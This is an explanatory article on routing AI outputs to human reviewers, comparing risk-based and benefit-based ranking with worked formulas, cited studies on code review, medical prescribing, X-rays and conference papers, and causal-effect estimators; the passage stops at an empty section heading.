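# Choosing which AI outputs humans review: by risk of harm or by the difference review makes

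## Why only some AI outputs reach a human, and how they are chosen

In human review, a person sees an AI system's output, such as an answer, decision, label or proposed action, before it takes effect and can accept, change or block it. Many AI systems produce far more outputs than people can read, so an organisation that uses human review needs a routing rule for choosing which ones to review. It must also stay within a review budget, which is the number of outputs or hours of work its reviewers can handle in a given period. The usual rule is to review the outputs most likely to be wrong or harmful. Some researchers now argue for reviewing the outputs where a reviewer would make the most difference, which are not always the same ones.

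Code review shows how quickly AI output can exceed what people have time to review. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a second developer usually reads before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose roughly ninefold.

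Reviews with a written comment also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent of pull requests, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half. The share of pull requests that received automated AI review rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent.

It is hard to say whether this did damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses defects, incidents and maintenance costs. The flat rate is equally consistent with the company having dropped only the reviews of little use and with extra defects that had not surfaced yet. He and colleagues list how to allocate scarce human attention as an open question. Their company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no cap on spending for the tools, so the pressure on human review may be milder elsewhere. Still, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits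 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found the same trend in leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code rose and human review comments per line fell.

Reviewers who get no rule for choosing which outputs to check make up their own. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave domain experts 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others chose borderline grades, or the kinds of answer where they expected the AI to award points unjustly. Some concentrated on answers that were easy and pleasant to grade.

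### Review, audit and handover

The timing of a check limits what it can prevent. In a Utah pilot, an AI from the health technology company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. If that proves safe, clinicians check renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in the last phase they check only a random sample. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a practitioner still had to authorize every request about three months after launch. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a later pilot, in which another company's AI writes first prescriptions for acne, also has three stages of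 physician review.

Only the opening phase of the Doctronic pilot counts as review. A check made after the pharmacy has the prescription is an audit, which may find an error too late to help that patient but can still lead to a better system for later ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, makes a similar distinction. Real-time oversight stops or changes single outputs before harm occurs, while systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and leads to retraining or redesign.

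An audit can test people's understanding instead of the output. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of AI-assisted research and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without AI help. If they cannot, work that depends on that research would stop until they can.

Review also differs from handing a case over. In a handover the person makes the whole decision, and the AI's answer need not play any part. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, wrote this down as a budget problem. Let g(x) be the algorithm's error on case x, and f(x, k) the error that remains when people spend k units of effort on it, where a unit can be some amount of time or one more doctor's opinion. A planner with B units in total divides the cases into a set S for the algorithm and a set T for people, and chooses the effort k_x for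 each case in T, so as to minimize

Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, k_x) over T, subject to Σ k_x ≤ B.

A reviewer starts from the AI's output, which may help or mislead them. Raghu and colleagues allowed for cases where people see the algorithm's prediction, and noted that it would be hard to model in advance how they would use it. The error rate of people working alone is therefore a weak guide to how well they perform as reviewers.

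### The common routing rules

Random sampling requires no information about the outputs, and it reaches places where nobody thought to look. However, it wastes effort. If 2 percent of outputs are wrong, reviewers will on average find nothing to fix in 98 of every 100 they check. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), a study of how to spread human effort over AI assessments of conference papers, recommends full human review of a random fraction alongside any targeted rule, because AI errors tend to repeat across cases and go unnoticed where no person looks.

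Sampling can also be uneven when human review is meant to correct an AI-based estimate and no single output needs fixing. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) shifted human labels between tasks as they learned where the AI's predictions were hardest to correct. They achieved the same accuracy as spreading labels evenly, with up to 22.7 percent fewer labels in one comparison and 4.5 percent fewer in another.

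Confidence ranking sends reviewers the outputs the model is least certain about first. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability m(x), the simplest measure of uncertainty that Raghu and colleagues used is m(x)(1 − m(x)), which peaks at 0.25 when m(x) is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when m(x) is 0.9. The probabilities can be inaccurate as long as wrong outputs rank as less certain than right ones. The ranking misses errors the model makes with high confidence, and it doesn't account for how much harm an error would do.

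A predicted-harm score also accounts for how harmful an output could be, typically by using a separate model to estimate how likely the output is to do damage and how bad the damage would be. Building that model requires a common scale for severity and a record of how earlier outputs turned out, and such records contain little data where harm is rare or slow to appear.

An operator can also decide in advance to review whole categories, such as every payment above a set amount, instead of scoring outputs. Doctronic's AI must pass a prescription renewal to a physician when the case is complex, the information conflicts or the guidelines do not cover it, and it may not handle controlled substances or start new prescriptions. Laws also set some categories, such as the high-risk systems that must have human oversight under the EU's AI Act. The operator must be able to recognise a category from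 the information available at the time, which is easy for a sum of money and much harder for "clinical complexity". The number of outputs in a category can also grow with volume. If the volume of payments doubles, so does the number above the limit, and the review budget may no longer cover them.

All of these rules can run without any information about the reviewer.

### Two outcomes for every output

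The harm that follows from an AI output may depend on whether a person reviews it. Y(0) is the harm if nobody does, and Y(1) is the harm if somebody does, both measured in the same unit, such as dollars or hours of repair work. Statisticians call such a pair potential outcomes. Suppose a pull request contains a bug that would take 40 hours to repair after release, and a reviewer would spot most of the problem and cut the repair to 5 hours. Then Y(0) = 40, Y(1) = 5, and review saves 35 hours. If the reviewer would approve the change without reading it, Y(1) stays at 40 and review saves nothing. If the change is sound but the reviewer would break it, Y(0) might be 0 and Y(1) might be 6, so review adds 6 hours of repair work.

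The company either has the change reviewed or does not, so only one of the two outcomes occurs. A log of corrections does not show the other. Doctronic uses a published scale of medical risk to analyse cases in which its AI and the supervising clinicians disagree, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists ratings from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are informed guesses at Y(0), the outcome without review, because during the first phase a renewal goes out only if the clinician authorizes it.

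A routing rule therefore has to work with averages over similar outputs. Let x stand for what the operator knows about an output before review, for instance its type, its confidence score and the money at stake. Two definitions follow:

Risk: r(x) = E[Y(0) | x]

Review effect: E[Y(0) − Y(1) | x] = r(x) − E[Y(1) | x]

E[… | x] means the expected value for outputs with the same x. Risk, r(x), is the expected harm if nobody reviews the output. The review effect is the expected harm without review minus the expected harm with it, so it is positive when review reduces harm and negative when review increases it. Under risk ranking, reviewers start with the outputs that have the highest r(x) and work down until the budget runs out. Under benefit ranking, they start with the outputs that have the largest estimated review effect.

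Ranking outputs by risk and ranking them by the effect of review can give different orders because E[Y(1) | x], the expected harm that remains after review, may vary a great deal from one output to the next. This remaining harm also depends on the reviewer. Review by a specialist with an hour to spare has a different effect from review by a tired generalist at the end of a shift, even though the output's risk is the same.

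The Dagstuhl framework makes nearly the same comparison without the notation. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and stepping in when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by how far it makes harms less likely and less severe, which amounts to comparing Y(1) with Y(0). They say oversight can work through handover, error detection or synergy. In synergy, people override wrong outputs and leave good ones alone, and at best the person and AI together outperform either one alone. Synergy is the most demanding form, and it is the only one for which they say that oversight also reduces the risks human intervention itself introduces. The review effect counts those risks for every output a person sees, because a reviewer who spoils a good answer raises Y(1).

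A fixed review budget can go to the outputs with the highest risk or to those where review would make the most difference. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) considers a version of this choice for budgets between 5 and 50 percent of cases, and separates cases where a person's input would improve the decision from those where the model is merely uncertain. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) illustrate the choice in *Risk Is Not Review Value* with two wrong answers from an AI assistant. One looks highly suspicious, so risk ranking puts it first, but to correct it a reviewer would have to untangle an ambiguous claim about scope. The other looks only moderately suspicious, and contains a number that the reviewer can correct directly from the cited table.

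Park and colleagues then built a test set of 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, and compared two review queues with room for 144 answers each. Both queues consisted almost entirely of wrong answers. The queue ranked by risk alone held about 43 errors that could be repaired from the source data. The queue ranked by risk, repairability and severity held about 102, but it left out more of the severe errors. No human reviewers took part, and a fixed rule decided which errors counted as repairable.

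## When the riskiest output is not the best one to review

Ranking outputs by risk wastes effort when reviewers can do little about the outputs at the top of the queue. Splitting the effect of review into parts that an operator could estimate separately helps show when that happens.

### What one review is worth

Take a group of outputs that look alike to the operator before review, and let p be the chance that one of them is wrong. If it is wrong, the reviewer recognises the error and puts it right with probability c, the catch rate, and the correction averts harm h. If it is good, the reviewer makes it worse with probability f, and this false correction causes harm g. Errors the reviewer misses do the same harm as they would without review, and good outputs the reviewer leaves alone do none, so neither affects the comparison. That leaves

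review effect = p·c·h − (1 − p)·f·g.

Here are three invented outputs, all with h = 10, g = 4 and f = 0.05:

| Output | Chance wrong (p) | Catch rate (c) | Harm averted | Harm added | Review effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 1.24 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.196 | −0.096 |

If a correction removes all the harm of an error, the risk is p·h, which is 6 for A, 2 for B and 0.2 for C. If there is time for only one review, ranking by risk selects A. Ranking by benefit selects B, and reviewing B prevents more than twice as much harm as reviewing A. For example, A might be a legal argument that the reviewer cannot follow, and B a sum they can check with a calculator.

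Reviewing C increases total harm. Among 1,000 outputs like it, 20 are wrong and the reviewer corrects 10 of them, which prevents 100 units of harm. The reviewer also spoils 49 of the 980 good ones, which adds 196 units. The harm prevented equals the harm added when p/(1 − p) = f·g/(c·h), which for this reviewer means an error rate of about 3.8 percent. Below that rate, it is better not to review an output, even if the reviewer has time. As an AI system improves, more of its outputs fall below the break-even rate, unless reviewers also become less likely to spoil good work.

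The formula treats every output as either right or wrong, so h has to account for partial repairs. In the earlier example of the buggy pull request, h is the 35 hours of repair work that review saves.

Ranking cases by a difference predates the current work on AI review. Raghu and colleagues gave each case a triage score, the expected human error minus the expected algorithm error, and left the cases with the highest scores to the algorithm. They tested this on retinal photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5 percent and the algorithm about 4 percent, but the best division of cases between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5 percent. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40 percent of the images, so doctors could focus on the rest. Doctors were handed these cases to diagnose rather than asked to review the algorithm's output, so their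 own error rate takes the place of the catch rate.

### When reviews take different amounts of time

If the budget is in hours, a long review can displace several shorter ones that together prevent more harm. Ranking outputs by review effect per minute accounts for this. Suppose B takes 10 minutes to review and A takes 3. Reviewing B then prevents 0.12 units of harm per minute and reviewing A prevents 0.17, so A ranks higher. Three outputs like A would take 9 minutes and prevent 1.56 units of harm, against 1.24 for B.

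However, this ranking can fail because an unfinished review usually has no effect. If A and B are the only candidates and the reviewer has 10 minutes, starting with A leaves 7 minutes, which is too short for B. The total effect is then 0.52, whereas reviewing only B would have given 1.24. Finding the exact best set is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable combination of items whose total weight fits in a bag. Here the weight is the review time and the value is the review effect. The problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently.

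An operator rarely needs to worry about this. If review times are in whole minutes, a program can find the best selection for a budget of one minute, then two, and so on up to the full budget. The simple ranking also comes close when each review is short compared with the budget. Its shortfall is less than the effect of the first output that doesn't fit, which is small in a 40-hour week of reviews. If all reviews take equally long, the ranking is exact, and reviewers work down the list until time runs out or the effects turn negative.

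### When risk ranking gives the right order

If c, h, f, g and review time are the same for every output, the review effect equals p·(c·h + f·g) − f·g. This increases linearly with p, so ranking by risk puts the outputs in the right order, though it does not show where to stop reviewing. The order is still right when severity varies, as long as reviewers never spoil good outputs and prevent the same share of harm in every case, because the review effect is then a fixed fraction of the risk.

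The parts can also vary without changing the order. A catch rate that rises with risk strengthens the order, and a large difference in risk can make up for one that falls. A is three times as likely to be wrong as B, so a catch rate of just 22 percent would put it level with B, whose catch rate is 70 percent.

A score also doesn't have to rank every case correctly to choose the right ones for review. *The Amenability Framework* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2025) distinguishes two conditions for a score that does not estimate effects. Under the stricter condition, ranking by the score gives the same order as ranking by the effect. Under the weaker one, the score only has to put the same cases in the top k, where k is the number of reviews the budget allows. With a budget of two reviews, ranking by risk and ranking by benefit both choose A and B.

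In advertising and customer retention, companies often target the people with the highest predicted chance of buying or leaving. Fernández-Loría and Loría argue that this works when the prediction tracks what they call amenability, or how easily an intervention can influence someone. For AI outputs, the counterpart is how easily a reviewer can correct an error. Riskier outputs could be easier or harder to correct. Crude errors are easy for a scoring model to flag and for a person to fix, but AI systems also tend to make more mistakes on hard problems, which are hard to check.

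*When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría, 2022) formalizes the second possibility with a model in which an outcome occurs when an underlying index crosses a threshold, and the intervention shifts everyone's index by the same amount. The paper compares this to having one chance to push a guest into the water at a pool party. A guest far from the edge will stay dry even if pushed, and one right at the edge may be about to jump anyway.

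In review, the outcome is the output turning out well, and the reviewer supplies the push. If the push is a modest 0.5 on the paper's logistic scale, review does the most good for outputs that would have a 56 percent risk of turning out badly without it. Below that risk, riskier outputs gain more from review, and above it they gain less. The same push prevents about 37 percent of bad outcomes among outputs with a 10 percent risk, 24 percent at a 50 percent risk, and only 6 percent at a 90 percent risk.

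The model favours risk ranking when nearly all of a system's outputs are well below even odds of being wrong, or when reviewers are very effective. Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated a population with cases on both sides of the peak. With the modest push, ranking by closeness to 50 percent achieved 88 percent of the possible gain over random selection, while ranking by the prediction itself achieved 25 percent in whichever direction worked better. With a push four times as strong, ranking by closeness to 50 percent did slightly worse than random selection, while starting with the cases least likely to turn out well, which for review means the riskiest, achieved 78 percent of the possible gain.

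No reordering of the risk scores helps when review makes more difference to some outputs than to others with the same risk. If two answers are each 20 percent likely to be wrong, but only one cites a source that the reviewer can open, the operator needs information other than risk to tell them apart.

### Human input that could change the decision

A reviewer may know much more than the AI and still make no difference, because the best decision would be the same either way. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Let b be the current belief about the facts, and V(b) the expected reward of the best action under that belief. If H is what the reviewer would report, then

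value of information = E[V(b after hearing H)] − V(b).

Suppose a hospital should treat a patient whenever the chance of disease exceeds one in six, or about 17 percent. The AI puts one patient's chance at 60 percent, and a radiologist's reading would move it to 30 or 90 percent. The hospital would treat the patient either way, so the reading has no value for this decision. The AI puts another patient's chance at 20 percent, and a reading could lower it to 10 percent. This smaller shift matters more because the hospital would then decide not to treat the patient.

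*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* tested whether the cases where a radiologist's reading added most to the prediction were also those where it had most decision value. It used 500 chest X-rays, an AI classifier, and existing readings by five radiologists for five conditions, which gave 25 pairs of radiologist and condition. The radiologists and their knowledge stayed the same while the weight given to each kind of correct decision changed. When both kinds counted equally, the correlation was positive in all 25 pairs and averaged 0.48. When correctly identifying disease counted five times as much, the average was −0.05. When correctly ruling it out counted five times as much, treatment made sense only above a disease probability of five in six. Few cases were near that threshold, and in 18 of the 25 pairs no reading had any estimated decision value.

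The study then compared ways to choose which X-rays a radiologist should read. With equal rewards and the radiologist reading 20 percent of cases, ranking by decision value gained 0.164 in reward per case over using the AI alone. Ranking by how close the AI's probability was to the decision threshold gained 0.144, ranking by how much the radiologist would add to the prediction gained 0.092, and random choice gained 0.076. With disease counting five times as much, the top two rules were nearly tied at 0.191 and 0.189. Ranking by closeness to the threshold therefore achieved most of the benefit without any information about the reviewer. The threshold must reflect how serious each kind of mistake is, and it is rarely at 50 percent.

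Value of information is an upper limit on what review can achieve. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the reduction in expected loss if someone used the information optimally, and notes that people may misread an AI's advice or give it too much or too little weight. The X-ray study also assumed optimal use, since a statistical model turned each reading into the best action. Information used optimally can never have negative value. When the reviewer in the earlier example objects to an output like C, the output is wrong only about 17 percent of the time. The best response is to ignore the objection, so the value of information is zero, but the review effect is −0.096 because the reviewer acts on it.

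### Errors that can be repaired

Park and colleagues compared two review queues. The one that took repairability into account used a priority score, which multiplied the estimated chance that an answer is wrong by a repairability score and a severity score, then divided the result by review time. This is the first term of the review effect per unit of time. The priority score has no term for false corrections, so an output like C would still get a positive score.

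With 360 wrong answers and room for 144 reviews, at least 60 percent of the wrong answers had to go unreviewed. Risk ranking left 60.5 percent unreviewed and the priority score left 60.0 percent, both close to that minimum. But the risk queue held far fewer repairable errors, so 88.1 percent of wrong answers were still exposed after repair, compared with 71.6 percent under the priority score.

The difference comes from which types of error entered the queue. In a typical run, the priority score produced these results:

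| Type of error | Repairability | Severity | Share left unreviewed | Errors the benchmark counts as repairable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 7% | 60 of 60 |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 50% | 60 of 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78% | 32 of 60 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 63% | 0 of 120 |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 100% | 0 of 60 |

A wrong conclusion is three times as severe as a wrong number on this scale, but the priority score ranks it lower because it is hard to repair. Weighted by severity, the share of error left unreviewed rose from 0.549 under risk ranking to 0.668 under the priority score. An operator who cares most about severe errors might prefer risk ranking, especially if reviewers can withhold answers they can't repair. The benchmark gives no credit for withholding an answer.

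The result also comes partly from how the study was set up. Park and colleagues set the repairability scores by hand for each type of error, and their rule for what counts as repaired also depends largely on the type, so a queue that favours the types the rule accepts will do well. When they raised both components of the repairability score by 0.2, the advantage disappeared, at 0.888 against 0.881. It survived in 84 percent of trials with random changes of up to 0.3. The choice of ranking can therefore matter a great deal when repairability varies, but how much it varies for real reviewers remains to be measured.

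### Choosing which parts of an output to check

A reviewer does not have to check a whole output. *When Should Humans Step In?* divides an AI's assessment into parts and asks which of them a person should judge, given that the AI's scores for all of them are already available. For a part j, under a linear model, the value of asking is

(relevance of the unpredicted human judgment to the outcome)² × (variance of the human judgment that the AI scores do not explain).

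Both factors have to be large. A person's view on a part that does not affect the final decision is worth little, however surprising it is. The size of the gap between AI and human scores is also a poor guide to what needs review. If an AI rates the clarity of every paper exactly one point too high, subtracting a point corrects the error without human review. If it gives nearly every paper the same score for originality, its scores are almost no help in predicting what a person would say.

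The study applied this to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. Three inexpensive language models scored each paper on ten aspects, and a statistical model combined those scores with human judgments on a few aspects to predict the paper's average reviewer score. With GPT-5-mini's scores alone, the average error was about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. The error was 0.481 with human judgments on all ten aspects and 0.475 with the AI scores plus human judgments on only three. With the other two models, the error using three human-judged aspects was within 0.013 points of the error using all ten.

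Those three were always originality, significance, and whether the evidence supports the claims. Choosing the aspects where the model predicted the most disagreement between the AI and the reviewers is similar to risk ranking. It did worse by 0.08 to 0.14 points when two aspects were allowed. Choosing by relevance alone was significantly worse than random choice in 11 of 18 set-ups.

In this study, a language model extracted the human judgments from existing reviews; reviewers were not asked about selected aspects. The target was the average score from those same reviews, which makes prediction easier. When the judgments came from one reviewer and the target from the others, human judgments of three aspects still closed 89 to 95 percent of the gap between using AI scores alone and using them with all the human judgments. The time saved is unknown, because a reviewer has to read most of a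 paper before judging any part of it. The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper, so a conference could put them on its review form.

The formula also misses aspects that rarely come up. It never selected ethics, because fewer than 4 percent of reviews mentioned it and human judgments of it hardly varied. The paper recommends that organisations name such aspects in advance and always have a person judge them. Doing so added one question per paper and changed the prediction error by at most 0.0071 points.

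### Extra reviewers for borderline papers

Conferences also decide which papers get additional reviewers. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026) propose giving spare reviewers to papers near the line between acceptance and rejection. Before human review begins, a language model would compare papers in pairs, and the resulting ranking would be used to identify those that are probably borderline. People would still make every decision, without seeing the ranking. The proposal relies on value-of-information reasoning, since a fourth review of a clearly weak paper will rarely change the decision.

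Epstein and colleagues estimate the benefit as (ρs − s²)·N·Δ, where N is the number of papers, s is the number of spare reviews per paper, ρ is the share of selected papers that are actually borderline, and Δ is how much more often one review changes the decision on a borderline paper than on other papers. When they tested the ranking on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2025, 41 percent of the papers it selected were borderline, compared with the 30 percent expected from random choice. They estimated Δ at 0.024, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.045.

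For a conference with 30,000 papers and 9,000 spare reviews, allocating those reviews by the ranking would improve about 24 more decisions than allocating them at random, with a range of about 3 to 45 across the confidence interval for Δ. Epstein and colleagues estimate that the ranking would cost about $1,800 with bulk pricing, or $75 per improved decision. That is cheap, but the gain is small for 9,000 reviews, mainly because the ranking is only modestly better than chance at finding borderline papers.

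Even 24 may be too high. Epstein and colleagues estimated Δ by removing one existing review at a time and checking whether a statistical model then predicted a different decision. This measures how sensitive decisions are to a review, but a changed decision is not necessarily a better one. They say that only a randomized trial of extra reviews could show the causal effect.

They also answer several objections. One is that the extra reviews should go to the strongest papers, so that the best work gets in, or to the weakest, whose authors most need feedback. They reply that awards can wait until after acceptance, that authors can get feedback in other ways, and that accept-or-reject decisions are most sensitive near the acceptance threshold. Another objection is that language models may favour some kinds of paper. They answer that the bias would mostly affect which papers get extra scrutiny.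 They also recommend assigning some of the spare reviews at random, so that having a fourth reviewer does not identify a paper as borderline.

Changing a borderline decision may also not be worth much. If two papers are almost equally good, accepting the wrong one does little harm, so h is small exactly where a reviewer is most likely to change the result. Counting improved decisions treats them all as equally valuable. The same problem can arise for AI outputs on a sliding scale, such as grades or credit scores. It is less of a concern when the probability is borderline but the possible outcomes are very different. For example, if a scan has a 50 percent chance of showing cancer, missing the cancer could still be fatal.

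## Estimating how much review would change each outcome

The review effect is easy to calculate from the catch rate, the rate of false corrections, and the harm that an uncaught error or a false correction would cause, but operators don't have these numbers for a new output. They may have a record of earlier outputs, only some of which people reviewed, and they can use it to try to estimate how much review changes the outcome for outputs of a given kind.

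Most of the methods come from medicine and marketing, where they are used to estimate how much a drug or an advertisement changes each outcome. In their terms, review is a treatment, and an effect that differs from case to case is a heterogeneous treatment effect. The review effect is then a conditional average treatment effect (CATE), but with the opposite sign from most papers, which subtract the untreated outcome from the treated one.

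### Four things review can do to an output

Marketers use uplift models to predict how much an action changes a customer's behaviour, as opposed to the behaviour itself. *Adapting Neural Networks for Uplift Models* (2020) describes four groups of customers. Persuadables buy only if the company calls them, sure things buy either way, lost causes never buy, and do-not-disturbs buy only if the company leaves them alone. AI outputs divide in the same way:

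| | Good after review | Bad after review |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad without review** | Review rescues it | It stays bad |
| **Good without review** | It was fine anyway | Review spoils it |

Among 100 outputs like B in the earlier example, review fixes 14 bad ones, leaves 6 bad, makes no difference to 76 that were fine, and makes 4 fine ones bad. Risk ranking counts all 20 that were bad before review, while benefit ranking subtracts the 4 from the 14 after weighting each by the harm involved.

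Outcome data do not usually show whether review rescued an output, spoiled it or made no difference. If a reviewed output turns out badly, it may have been bad from the start, or the reviewer may have spoiled it. Average outcomes don't show this either. Suppose 20 of every 100 unreviewed outputs go wrong, and 10 of every 100 reviewed ones. Reviewers may have rescued 10 and spoiled none, or rescued 20 and spoiled 10. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that different individual effects can produce identical data. The average effect is enough for choosing which outputs to review, but an operator deciding whether its reviewers need training would want to know how many outputs they rescue and how many they spoil.

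An operator who has kept both the AI's original output and the reviewer's version can tell the groups apart if the correct answer comes out later. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) use this in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* to evaluate systems that hand cases to people. When they have both the human's and the model's prediction for a case, they can identify how handing it to a person affects accuracy on that case. This works when the only harm is being wrong, and only for cases that people have already handled.

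### Two models and the difference between them

For each past output, every estimator needs the features x, a flag W that is 1 if a person reviewed the output and 0 if not, and the harm Y that followed. It returns a function that estimates the review effect for any new output. As a running example, take one kind of output that is either harmful (Y = 1) or harmless (Y = 0). It does harm 30 percent of the time without review and 10 percent with it, so the true review effect is 0.20. People review a random fifth of these outputs.

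The simplest method is the T-learner, where T stands for "two". One model learns to predict harm from the unreviewed outputs, and a second learns from the reviewed ones. The estimated effect of reviewing an output is the first model's prediction minus the second's. If the predictions are 0.30 and 0.10, for example, the estimated reduction in harm is 0.20. Both models can use any prediction method.

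The weakness is that each model is fitted to predict harm, and neither is fitted to estimate the difference review makes. Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, simulated a treatment with no effect, given to 10 percent of cases on one side of the data and 90 percent on the other. The outcome followed a jagged curve. Where the treated or untreated group had few cases, its model fitted the curve badly, and subtracting one model's predictions from the other's produced effects that did not exist. Unreviewed outputs usually far outnumber reviewed ones, so an operator should expect this problem.

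An alternative, the S-learner, trains a single model with W as one more feature, then predicts each output's harm twice, with W set to 0 and to 1. It tends to err in the opposite direction, toward finding no effect. If the fitted model doesn't use W, which can easily happen when other features predict harm much better, the estimated effect is exactly zero for every output. Künzel and colleagues found that this bias is an advantage when the treatment has no effect in most cases.

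The X-learner was designed for data in which one group is much larger than the other. It starts with the T-learner's two models and uses them to estimate each output's unobserved outcome. Suppose they predict harm of 0.30 without review and 0.10 with review. For a reviewed output, the X-learner subtracts the harm that occurred from the harm predicted without review, giving 0.30 if the output was harmless and −0.70 if it was harmful. For an unreviewed output, it subtracts the harm predicted with review from the harm that occurred, giving −0.10 if the output was harmless and 0.90 if it was harmful. Two more models, one for each group, learn to predict these effects from x, and the final estimate is a weighted average of their predictions. When people review a fifth of the outputs, the usual weights are 0.8 for the model trained on reviewed outputs and 0.2 for the other. The first gets more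 weight because the missing outcomes for reviewed outputs are estimated by the T-learner model that was trained on more data.

In simulations by Künzel and colleagues, the X-learner was never the worst method, though no method was always the best. It needs four models, and Zhang, Li and Liu (2020), in *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modelling and uplift modelling*, warn that this raises the risk of overfitting, or mistaking noise for a pattern. Errors in the first-stage models also carry over to the second stage. If the model for unreviewed outputs predicts 0.50 where the truth is 0.30, the filled-in effects for reviewed outputs average 0.40 when the true effect is 0.20.

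### Comparing surprises

The R-learner, which Nie and Wager (2017) introduced in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, uses two different preliminary models. One predicts harm from x without regard to whether anyone reviewed the output; call this m(x). The other predicts the chance that someone would review it; call this e(x). Statisticians know e(x) as the propensity score. In the running example m is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26, and e is 0.2. The method then finds the effect function τ(x) that minimizes

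Σ [(Y − m(x)) + (W − e(x))·τ(x)]².

Each bracket is the difference between an actual value and its expected value, for harm in the first and review in the second. Reviewed outputs had 0.16 less harm than expected, on average, and 0.8 more review than expected, which gives 0.16/0.8 = 0.20. Unreviewed outputs had 0.04 more harm and 0.2 less review than expected, which also gives 0.04/0.2 = 0.20.

This helps when harm depends on x in complicated ways but the effect of review is simple, because τ(x) no longer has to include the complications. Nie and Wager proved that, for one class of models, even moderately accurate versions of m and e give the same error bounds as perfect ones. A badly wrong e still biases the result. If the operator believes people review 40 percent of these outputs but they actually review 20 percent, the estimate drops to 0.16 even if m is perfect. Outputs that people almost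 always or almost never review carry little weight in the estimate, since W − e is close to zero for most of them.

### The doubly robust score

Kennedy's DR-learner combines the T-learner's predictions with a correction for their errors. Let μ₀ be the predicted harm without review and μ₁ the predicted harm with it. Each output gets the score

μ₀ − μ₁ + (1 − W)(Y − μ₀)/(1 − e) − W(Y − μ₁)/e.

The operator fits μ₀, μ₁ and e on one part of the data, calculates scores on another part, and trains a final model to predict those scores from x. It can then swap the parts and average the results. Separating the parts keeps the first models from scoring outputs they were trained on.

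In the running example, μ₀ = 0.30, μ₁ = 0.10 and e = 0.2. A reviewed output that proved harmless scores 0.20 − (0 − 0.10)/0.2 = 0.70. One that proved harmful scores 0.20 − (1 − 0.10)/0.2 = −4.3. All four possible scores are:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 0.70 | −4.30 |
| Unreviewed | −0.175 | 1.075 |

Nine in ten reviewed outputs are harmless, so the average score across all reviewed outputs is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × (−4.3) = 0.20, the true effect. The unreviewed outputs also average 0.7 × (−0.175) + 0.3 × 1.075 = 0.20.

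No single output scores close to 0.20. The −4.3 is so large because people review only one output in five, so each reviewed output represents five. It does not mean that review did 4.3 units of damage. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.84, four times the effect being measured. With 100 outputs, the 95 percent margin of error on the average is about 0.17, nearly as large as the effect. With 10,000, it is about 0.017.

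The method is called "doubly robust" because the average score is right if either the harm predictions or e is correct. Suppose the operator puts μ₀ at 0.50 instead of 0.30. The T-learner would give an effect of 0.40, but the scores still average 0.20 if e is right, because the unreviewed outputs do less harm than predicted and the correction removes the excess. If the operator also wrongly puts e at 0.4, the average is about 0.13. Kennedy showed that the extra error depends on the product of the errors in the harm predictions and in e, so two small errors add little error to the estimate.

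The method becomes unreliable when e is small, because it divides by e. If people review only 1 percent of outputs, a harmful reviewed output scores −89.8, and a few such cases can determine the result. For this reason, the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends the R-learner instead when the effect is known to have a simple form, such as being the same for every case.

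### Causal forests and uplift trees

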